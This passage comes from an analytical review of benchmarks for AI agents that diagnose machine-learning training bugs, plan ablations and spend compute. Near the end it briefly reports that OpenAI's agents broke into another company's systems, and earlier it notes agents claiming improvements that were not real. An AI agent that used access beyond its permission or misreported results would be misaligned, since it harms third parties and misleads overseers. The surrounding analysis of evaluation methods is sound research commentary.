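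The requirement to repair all 50 bugs can explain most of this drop. An agent that repairs each bug independently with a probability of 21/22 will repair all 50 about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Each bug in the hardest tier may therefore be no harder to diagnose than a bug on its own, but the agent has 50 chances to miss one. The agreement is partly luck, because 21 successes out of 22 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 78% to 99%. In practice, bugs in the same repository also interfere with each other, and fixing one can reveal the next.

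For diagnosing a training failure, the easiest tier is probably the most relevant, since a run that has gone wrong usually has one or two causes. The 95% is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. In the paper's example of a tabular-data repository, the first bug alone pushed the score below the median of the public competition leaderboard. An agent can notice a drop that large in a single run, but it would have much more trouble noticing a loss of 2.32 instead of 2.30.

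Wu and colleagues also tried to work out what makes such tasks hard. Their Code Complexity Index groups ten properties of a repository and its repair into three scores, for the size of the repository, its dependencies and the size of the patch. A weighted sum of these scores predicts how many tasks an average model solves. The index explains 95.1% of the variation between eight public coding benchmarks, but this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers fitted the weights to the same eight benchmarks. When they predicted each benchmark from the other seven, the average error was still fairly small, at 4.8 percentage points.

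Patch size carried the most weight, about three times as much as the dependencies. It could be a misleading measure for training failures, though it makes sense for ordinary coding. The SmolLM3 bug would look very easy by patch size because its fix was tiny, yet it forced the team to restart from step 0. None of the ten properties measures how long a job has to run before the symptom appears, or how much its results vary between runs.

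It is also unclear how closely planted bugs resemble real ones. A language model chose them because they looked like plausible mistakes, and another language model may recognize such mistakes more easily than those engineers make. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on planted bugs in 200 other repositories, it rivaled much larger models on the benchmark. It may have learned what planted bugs tend to look like. But it also improved from 24% to 33% on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, so it must have learned something more general too.

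### A collection of bugs that people reproduced

*AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) collects 770 real bugs from 105 public repositories, reported between July 2016 and July 2026. It cites an earlier study of faults in existing benchmarks, which counted a fault as realistic if the original faulty code, the fix and the training data were all available. Only 18.5% of the faults it examined met that standard, and only 52% were reproducible.

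The researchers tried to reproduce the bugs by hand, spending about 1,640 hours on the whole dataset. They allowed three hours per bug and ran each reproduction three times with the random seeds fixed. A crash had to give exactly the reported error message every time. For a silent bug, the result had to be within 5% of the reported faulty value. They reproduced 652 bugs, or 84.7%.

AIFaultBench has no agent scores yet. It provides material for testing debugging tools, including the affected code, setup scripts and a script that triggers the bug. Whoever builds a test from it still has to decide what the agent may see and do. The records include links to fixes and the developers' discussions, which must be hidden from the agent. Hiding them may not be enough, because the bugs are public and some of the discussions are up to ten years old, so the answers may be in a model's training data. A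 grader would also need tests of whether a repair is correct, because reproducing a bug does not show that a patch has removed it.

In 46 of the 118 failed attempts to reproduce a bug, the researchers lacked something they needed, such as the right hardware, data or access credentials. In the other 72, the bug did not appear in the recorded version of the code, or changing software versions or randomness prevented reproduction. Such obstacles are ordinary when diagnosing a training run, but an agent tested only on the 652 reproducible bugs would not face them.

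The 5% rule also limits which silent bugs the collection can represent. In the example from the beginning, the faulty run ended at a loss of 2.32, so anything from about 2.20 to 2.44 would count as a reproduction, including the healthy run at 2.30. The rule works for a model whose accuracy has halved, but it can't confirm the small degradations that make large runs difficult to diagnose. No one could reproduce in three hours a fault that takes two days of training to appear. Many of the bugs also have little to do with training, since the collection includes AI agents and their supporting software.

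### Reading skill and experimental skill

OpenAI says that many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but not novel infrastructure. An agent could therefore do very well by reading thousands of lines of code and configuration, comparing them with the saved curves, and noticing a mistake that a person would take a day to find. This skill is valuable, but it is different from deciding which experiment should use the next few hundred GPU-hours. The score of 78% doesn't show how well Astra chooses experiments, and in the worst case all nine bugs it missed were the ones that required an experiment.

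There is a good case that most real bugs can be found by reading, and that a test made up mostly of such bugs is therefore fair. In the L4 study, logs and other existing measurements were enough to diagnose about 90% of the failures. The agent in Amazon's Plumbline, which could also run small checks, helped trace 50 of 61 problems down to the code. An agent that only reads could probably take over a large part of the work engineers do now.

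The reply is much weaker if bugs are weighted by the compute they consume. Suppose a team has 100 bugs, where 90 each require a 4 GPU-hour check and 10 each require a pair of standard 1-billion-parameter ablations. The 90 take 360 GPU-hours and the 10 take 5,760, or 94% of the total. If one of the 10 required a full-scale replay instead, the other 99 bugs would account for very little of the total. So an agent might diagnose 90% of the bugs and save only a small part of the compute.

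Testing the two skills separately would not be difficult. The same agent could attempt the same bugs twice, once with only the files and saved measurements and once with a fixed budget of GPU-hours as well. The difference between the scores would measure how much the agent gains from experiments. BuggyMLE's small repositories would be a convenient place to start, though the number of runs would have to be low enough that the agent could not try everything.

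Selection bias affects all of these results. OpenAI's set includes only bugs that a researcher eventually solved, so it leaves out failures like PaLM's loss spikes, whose root cause the team never found, and silent faults that nobody noticed. AIFaultBench has the same bias, because Shah and colleagues took the existence of a fix as evidence that developers had investigated the bug. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had met 50 hard bugs and given up on nine. Astra's success rate on all 50 would then be between 64% and 82%, depending on how many of those nine it could solve. It would probably be closer to 64%, since bugs that experienced researchers can't solve are likely to be hard for a model too.

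But selection also makes the agent look worse in one respect, because the set includes only bugs that people have solved, which puts the human score at 100%. Nobody has reported how a second researcher would do on the same bugs. Someone new to the experiment, with a day or two for each bug, might well fail on several of them. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the agent's 78% is above or below what a good researcher would score.

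The usefulness of an agent with this success rate depends on how hard its answers are to check. For a bug in a small experiment, an engineer can apply the proposed fix and know within an hour whether it works, so a 22% error rate is only a nuisance. On the hypothetical 50,000-GPU cluster, a two-arm replay of two days takes 4.8 million GPU-hours. If engineers tested every proposed cause that way and 22% were wrong, testing the wrong ones would take an average of about 1.1 million GPU-hours per diagnosis. The true figure could be higher, because failures that reach this stage are harder than average and Astra's success rate on them is unknown.

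## How AI agents choose experiments and spend compute

An agent with a limited number of GPU-hours has to decide which experiment to run next, whether to repeat it and when to stop. Debugging scores give little information about these decisions. Several studies examine them more directly, but mostly on jobs that take minutes or hours. The most detailed study is about web services, not model training.

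### Naming the right ablation

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can plan ablations. In one task, the model reads each of 83 machine-learning papers up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations, which are scored against those the authors ran. In the other, it reads each of 350 complete submissions to the ICLR conference and names two missing ablations, which are scored against those reviewers asked for. Three language models vote on whether a proposal matches, and their verdicts agree only moderately with human ones.

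The best system was GPT-5.4, tested for a revised version of the paper. It found 45% of the listed ablations, averaged over the two tasks, and about a third of its own proposals matched ones on the list. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including Astra, but the paper has no scores for them.

Ten doctoral students, who each planned the ablations for one paper, had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. F1 combines the share of the listed ablations that were found with the share of proposals that matched the list. The students could choose from 15 papers, so they probably picked subjects they knew, and ten papers is a small sample. The models were better at proposing to remove a component than to replace it, and the modifications they proposed were often just different hyperparameters. They also tended to propose as many ablations as they were allowed without putting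 the most informative first, which is a serious weakness when a team can run only one or two experiments.

Letting models work as agents, with access to files and commands, did not help. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.35 over the two tasks either way, and three of the four other models tested both ways did worse as agents.

A match with the authors' list is an imperfect sign that an experiment is informative. If a team is already 95% sure that removing a component will hurt the model, that ablation can provide at most 0.29 bits by the earlier entropy formula, while an ablation with two equally likely outcomes can provide a full bit. AblationBench gives both equal credit and ignores how much compute each one needs.

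Authors also usually run ablations to convince readers that each part of a method is useful, whereas engineers diagnosing a failure are looking for a part that does harm, which nobody may have thought of as a choice. An agent that had reproduced Hugging Face's whole list of ablations for SmolLM3 would still have missed the bad seeds. The reviewers' task is closer to diagnosis because they look for what is missing. Their suggestions also seem sensible, since authors accepted them for 41 of 50 sampled papers.

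Good proposals may also be missing from the list, but this more familiar objection seems to matter less. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals from GPT-5.4. Of these, 58 matched the authors' ablations, and only seven of the other 47 were valuable.

### Paying for the same bug again

Even an agent that picks sensible experiments can waste much of its budget running them. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that search for a good machine-learning program by growing a tree of attempts. At each step, the agent drafts a new program, repairs a broken one or tries to improve a working one. It then runs the program and uses the score to decide where in the tree to continue. But when a program crashes, the agent is shown the error message only while repairing that program. It can then repeat the same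 outdated function call in other branches, often dozens of times in one run.

The researchers added a debugging consultant that keeps one list of errors for the whole tree. For each crash, it briefly records what failed and, once some branch has solved the problem, what worked. The agent sees the relevant entries every time it writes or repairs a program. The consultant also abandons a branch if a program times out or leaves an empty log.

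They tested this on nine tabular prediction tasks, with ten two-hour runs per task, each on 22 CPU cores. With the consultant, the number of AIDE runs that won a gold medal, meaning a score in the top 10% of the human leaderboard, rose from 22 to 38 out of 90. The number of runs that produced no valid result fell from 17 to zero, and repeated encounters with a known bug fell from 46% to 7.8%.

The medal count makes the gain look broader than it was. Ten of AIDE's 16 extra medals came from one task, where it went from no gold medals to ten. ML-Master improved from 18 medals to 29, and ten of its 11 extra medals also came from a single task. The drop in failed runs is better evidence of a broad gain, because AIDE had at least one failure on each of the nine tasks. All runs used GPT-5-mini, a small model, because a frontier model would have cost about ten times as much per token. A stronger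 model might make fewer of these mistakes.

A shared list works well for crashes, which come with an error message and usually recur. It would be riskier for the failures that are hardest to diagnose. If the loss spikes by chance in a run with a new optimizer setting, the other branches could all avoid a harmless setting because it is on the list. The rule about timeouts could also hinder diagnosis, because an agent looking for the cause of a hang needs to study the job that timed out.

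AIDE also had the opposite problem. It often stopped after a few working programs, with much of its two hours left, and did not tune their settings. When the researchers told it to tune, scores rose on seven of the nine tasks, by as much as 0.388 on one. However, four of the ten original runs on that task had failed, and the other six averaged 0.969. If the failures counted as zero, the original average was 0.581, and avoiding them would raise it by the same 0.388. The same calculation reproduces the gains on three other tasks, so much of the apparent benefit of tuning may come from fewer failed runs.

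### Verdicts from a single run

ML-Master's search rule also rewards luck. A new program earns a positive reward if it runs without error and beats the best validation score so far. If none of the changes has any effect and the scores differ only by noise, the second program has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. After a baseline and 19 useless changes, the agent will on average have recorded

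1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 2.6

improvements, and its search will have favored the branches where they occurred. This is a verdict from a single run, built into the algorithm. It may partly explain why most of the improvements that agents claimed in the logs of *Open-Endedness Bench* were not real.

Evidence that agents change several things in one run is more indirect. AIDE allows only one change in the step that improves a working program, evidently to prevent this. Most tests of machine-learning agents score only the final program, so they do nothing to discourage the habit. An agent that changes five settings at once and raises the score has succeeded, even if two of the changes did harm. In a diagnosis, the same run would leave the cause unknown. Agents that learn from such scores therefore have little reason to learn to run controlled comparisons.

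### Why more tools did not help

One remedy is to give agents better diagnostic tools. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 67 tools that, for example, count missing values, check tensor shapes or detect when a training curve has leveled off. For each tool, they started from an agent's failure, worked out what evidence the agent had lacked, wrote a tool to supply it and reran the task. They kept the tool if it resolved the failure.

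One typical failure was to replace a whole network before checking whether the input data was on a sensible scale. Another was to accept a validation score without comparing it with a trivial baseline. For instance, if 90% of the examples belong to one class, 90% accuracy means very little, because a program that always guesses that class achieves the same accuracy.

They tested agents on 25 small synthetic tasks with ten attempts each. An attempt could last up to 50 steps or one hour, and in most cases it succeeded if it beat the starting program by more than 10%. Simply adding the tools lowered the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 from 64.8% to 62.4%, and two open coding models also did worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash was tested with and without extra guidance on how to investigate each task:

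| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| Guidance | 68.4% | 74.4% |

The tools lowered Gemini's score by 4 points without guidance and raised it by 6 points with guidance. Ablating one component at a time misses this kind of interaction. With 250 attempts per condition, each difference has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so neither is convincing alone, but the pattern was the same on ten further tasks from other sources. The guidance drew on known solutions, so nobody could provide it for a failure with an unknown cause.

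Training made the tools useful to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. With the tools, it succeeded in 35.6% of attempts before training and 69.2% after training on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. The choice of reward greatly affected what the model measured. When rewarded only for the final result, it made about nine tool calls per attempt but used only two different tools. When also rewarded for each well-chosen call, it made 11 calls per attempt using eight different tools.

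The second agent also relied on its tools' output. When the researchers hid that output, the agent's success rate fell by 14.8 points, compared with 1.6 points for the agent rewarded only for results. Rewording the output had little effect. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to base its next step on a measurement. However, the tasks were synthetic, and the additional reward required verified solutions to the training tasks, which are scarce in large training runs.

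### The first plausible story

The most detailed study of how agents reach a diagnosis comes from cloud operations. Large web applications consist of many small programs, called services, and a fault in one often causes errors or delays in another. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 diagnoses from ten combinations of agent and language model on the same 500 incidents. They had mapped how the fault spread in each incident, so they could check the agent's whole explanation as well as its final answer.

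The best combination of agent and model named the faulty service in 90% of incidents, but its explanations were much less complete. Even among its correct answers, the score for the links from one service to the next was only 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for the list of affected services. Replacing Qwen3.5-plus with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the link score for correct answers rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

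Lu and colleagues then read the 154 wrong diagnoses from these two combinations and classified the mistakes. The table lists six of the twelve types they found, with a comparable mistake in model training for each. The percentages overlap because one diagnosis can contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | Sonnet 4.6 (50 wrong diagnoses) | Qwen3.5-plus (104 wrong diagnoses) | Comparable mistake in model training |
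|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% | Calling a gradient norm abnormal without checking an earlier good run |
| No test of the claimed link between services | 54% | 68% | Blaming the new data loader without a run that differs only in the loader |
| Silence taken as a sign of health | 30% | 44% | Assuming that a rank with an empty log is working |
| Loudest symptom taken as the cause | 42% | 33% | Blaming the rank that crashed when it was waiting for another |
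| Early hypothesis kept despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% | Still suspecting the code after identical runs have failed at random steps |
| Source of evidence dropped after an error or empty reply | 0% | 13% | Giving up on a test because the first attempt ran out of memory |

Stopping at the first plausible explanation was common among wrong diagnoses, but it was not the most common mistake for either model. Sonnet's most common mistake was misreading what a measurement meant, which happened in 86% of its wrong answers. It reported a cause outside the permitted categories in 82% of them.

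Longer searches were not more accurate. With Claude Code, for example, wrong diagnoses took 63 rounds of queries on average and correct ones took 51. Hard incidents take longer to diagnose, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors. But an agent still searching well past its usual length is probably struggling, and that would be a sensible point to call an engineer.

Explicit reminders helped more. Lu and colleagues added prompts and tools that profile the data before the first query and remind the agent to check its reasoning against the evidence before it answers. On 400 other incidents, this raised the accuracy of one combination from 43.5% to 52.5% over five runs and increased the cost per incident from $0.09 to $0.16.

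Messy data is only one cause of these mistakes. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave open-source models ready-made alerts, a map of the system and a few simple tools, so the models had little to do except reason. The models still showed 16 common types of reasoning failure over 48,000 simulated incidents, and some of these types predicted whether the final answer was right.

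The habits in the table should carry over fairly well to training runs, since they concern the use of evidence in general, but the accuracy figures should not. The faults in the 500 incidents were injected deliberately, each incident had one or two faulty services from a known list, and the agents could find the answer by querying stored records. They never ran an experiment like the one that exposed SmolLM3's bad seeds. We can't tell from the study whether an agent with the same habits would do better when it can test its favorite explanation, or would run only the tests likely to confirm it.

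An incomplete explanation also causes more trouble in training than in running services. An operator who knows which service is faulty can often restart it without knowing how the fault spread. In a training run, an agent could name the right component but misjudge when it began to do damage, and so recommend a replay from a checkpoint that is already affected.

### From one GPU to the largest runs

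Tests of AI agents on language-model training are still very small. In the NanoGPT task from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent gets one H100 GPU and a program that trains a small language model. It has to reach a target quality in as little training time as possible. The score is (t₀ − t)/t₀, where t₀ is the original program's training time and t is that of the agent's version. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the original.

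Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this task, but OpenAI adds that the task does not show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Derisking means finding out beforehand what could go wrong at full scale, and a task on one GPU involves little of that. A single H100 cannot have a fault between pipeline stages, and the agent does not have to decide whether a proxy represents a larger run, because the small run is the real one. The agent can also correct a bad decision by training again.

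The budgets also differ. A related OpenAI test gives the agent five hours on one H100 to improve a small model by any method. A two-day arm on the hypothetical 50,000-GPU cluster uses 480,000 times as much compute. An agent working at that scale has to be right almost the first time, so it can't learn by trial and error as it could in the OpenAI test.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) notes that this claim is based on the company's own metrics. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

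Researchers at OpenAI also ask each other for less help with troubleshooting. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have declined, and attendance has fallen at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments. One team has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over these questions, so agents are probably answering many of them. Better infrastructure could explain part of the decline. The questions people take to a support channel are also likely to be ones that someone can answer from an error message or a configuration file.

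Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figure counts small clarifications together with interventions that rescued the task. If a person supplied the decisive idea, such as which component to suspect, the agent did the rest of the diagnosis but not the hardest part. An automatic classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. The figure covers research work in general, so the rate for debugging alone could be higher or lower.

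### What a better agent could save

The main reason to use agents at the largest scale is the work they can do before a rerun. An agent can read the logs of every rank without getting tired, and it costs little to run. In the cloud study, a diagnosis with Sonnet 4.6 cost $4.64, far less than even a small ablation. Many agents can also test different explanations at the same time, as long as each test needs only a few GPUs.

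This could save a lot of compute and time even if the agent runs nothing on the full cluster. With five equally likely suspects on the hypothetical run, running a control and then reverting one suspect at a time takes 9.6 million GPU-hours and eight days on average. An agent could first use small-scale proxies to set aside three of the five. If the real cause is one of the remaining two, the team needs 6 million GPU-hours and five days on average. If the agent set aside the real cause by mistake, the team has to test both remaining suspects and then go back to the other three, which raises the average to 12 million GPU-hours.

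With q as the probability of that mistake, the expected cost in millions of GPU-hours is

6(1 − q) + 12q = 6 + 6q

At q = 10%, this is 6.6 million, a saving of 3 million. Three pairs of standard 1-billion-parameter ablations would take only about 1,700 GPU-hours. The agent saves nothing once q reaches 60%, the error rate from setting aside three suspects at random. So an agent can be worth using even if it isn't very reliable, provided the team treats its verdicts as a ranking and is willing to go back to the suspects it set aside.

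Running more agents in parallel helps less than one might expect, because agents that share a model tend to fail on the same incidents. In the cloud study's test on 400 incidents, the original agent was right 43.5% of the time. If each of five attempts had that chance independently, at least one would be right in 94% of incidents, but the actual figure was 62.3%. When agents disagree, someone still has to find out which is right, and that takes an experiment if logs cannot settle it.

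Better agents can save only so much time and compute. Even an agent that always named the right cause would leave the team with a control and one revert to run, which together take 4.8 million GPU-hours and four days on a single cluster. A smarter agent cannot make the training steps run faster. Deterministic training would remove the need for a separate control, but that depends on the training software rather than the agent.

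OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. There is usually other work for its GPUs. When new security rules cut the compute allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning by 59.2% in one week in August, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. A full-scale rerun therefore has to compete with other research, even if the agent makes a convincing argument for it.

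People also decide whether large runs go ahead. OpenAI says that its staff still judge which results to pursue and whether to scale up or pause a system. After its agents broke into another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale training under stricter controls but held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer. It restarted one of them on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. An agent's access to compute can therefore depend on decisions unrelated to the quality of its diagnosis. On a smaller scale, Plumbline also has a human reviewer decide on any rerun outside the approved plan.

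The quality of an agent's explanation matters more when a reviewer must approve the compute. Before committing millions of GPU-hours, the reviewer needs to see which possible causes the agent tested, which it only considered, and what result would prove it wrong. The cloud study suggests that agents are weakest at this part of the work. In more than half of each model's wrong diagnoses, the explanation included a step the agent had never tested.

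Agents seem likely to shorten the search for a cause considerably, though how much depends on how well they choose among small experiments. The final confirmation will probably still take about as much compute as it does now.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how often an agent finds the right cause with a given number of GPU-hours when the logs are not enough to identify it. AblationBench tests plans that nobody carries out, and the cloud agents only read records. AIDE, ML-Master and the agents in MLToolBench do run experiments, but they use them to improve a score rather than to find a cause.

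A suitable test would give the agent a fixed compute budget and include only failures that it cannot diagnose from the code and logs alone. It would report accuracy at several budgets, such as 200, 2,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours. Two agents that both diagnose 60% of the cases with the largest budget might differ greatly in accuracy with the smallest, and the one that needs fewer experiments would be the better candidate for a large run. Dividing accuracy by GPU-hours would be misleading, because an agent that ran one lucky experiment would get an excellent ratio.

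The test should also include enough realistic noise that a single-seed result is sometimes wrong, and a few cases where two changes cause harm only in combination. Wrong answers should be penalized more heavily than admissions of uncertainty, because each confident mistake may lead a team to waste a full-scale rerun.

The compute required is probably one reason why no such test exists. A budget of 2,000 GPU-hours covers three pairs of standard 1-billion-parameter ablations, few enough that the agent has to choose which experiments to run. At that budget, evaluating one agent on 50 failures with three attempts at each could take 300,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than SmolLM3's main training run. Most universities couldn't afford this, but a frontier company could. OpenAI estimates that one part of the automated attacks it used to test Astra's safeguards took 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in the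 older and slower A100 chips.
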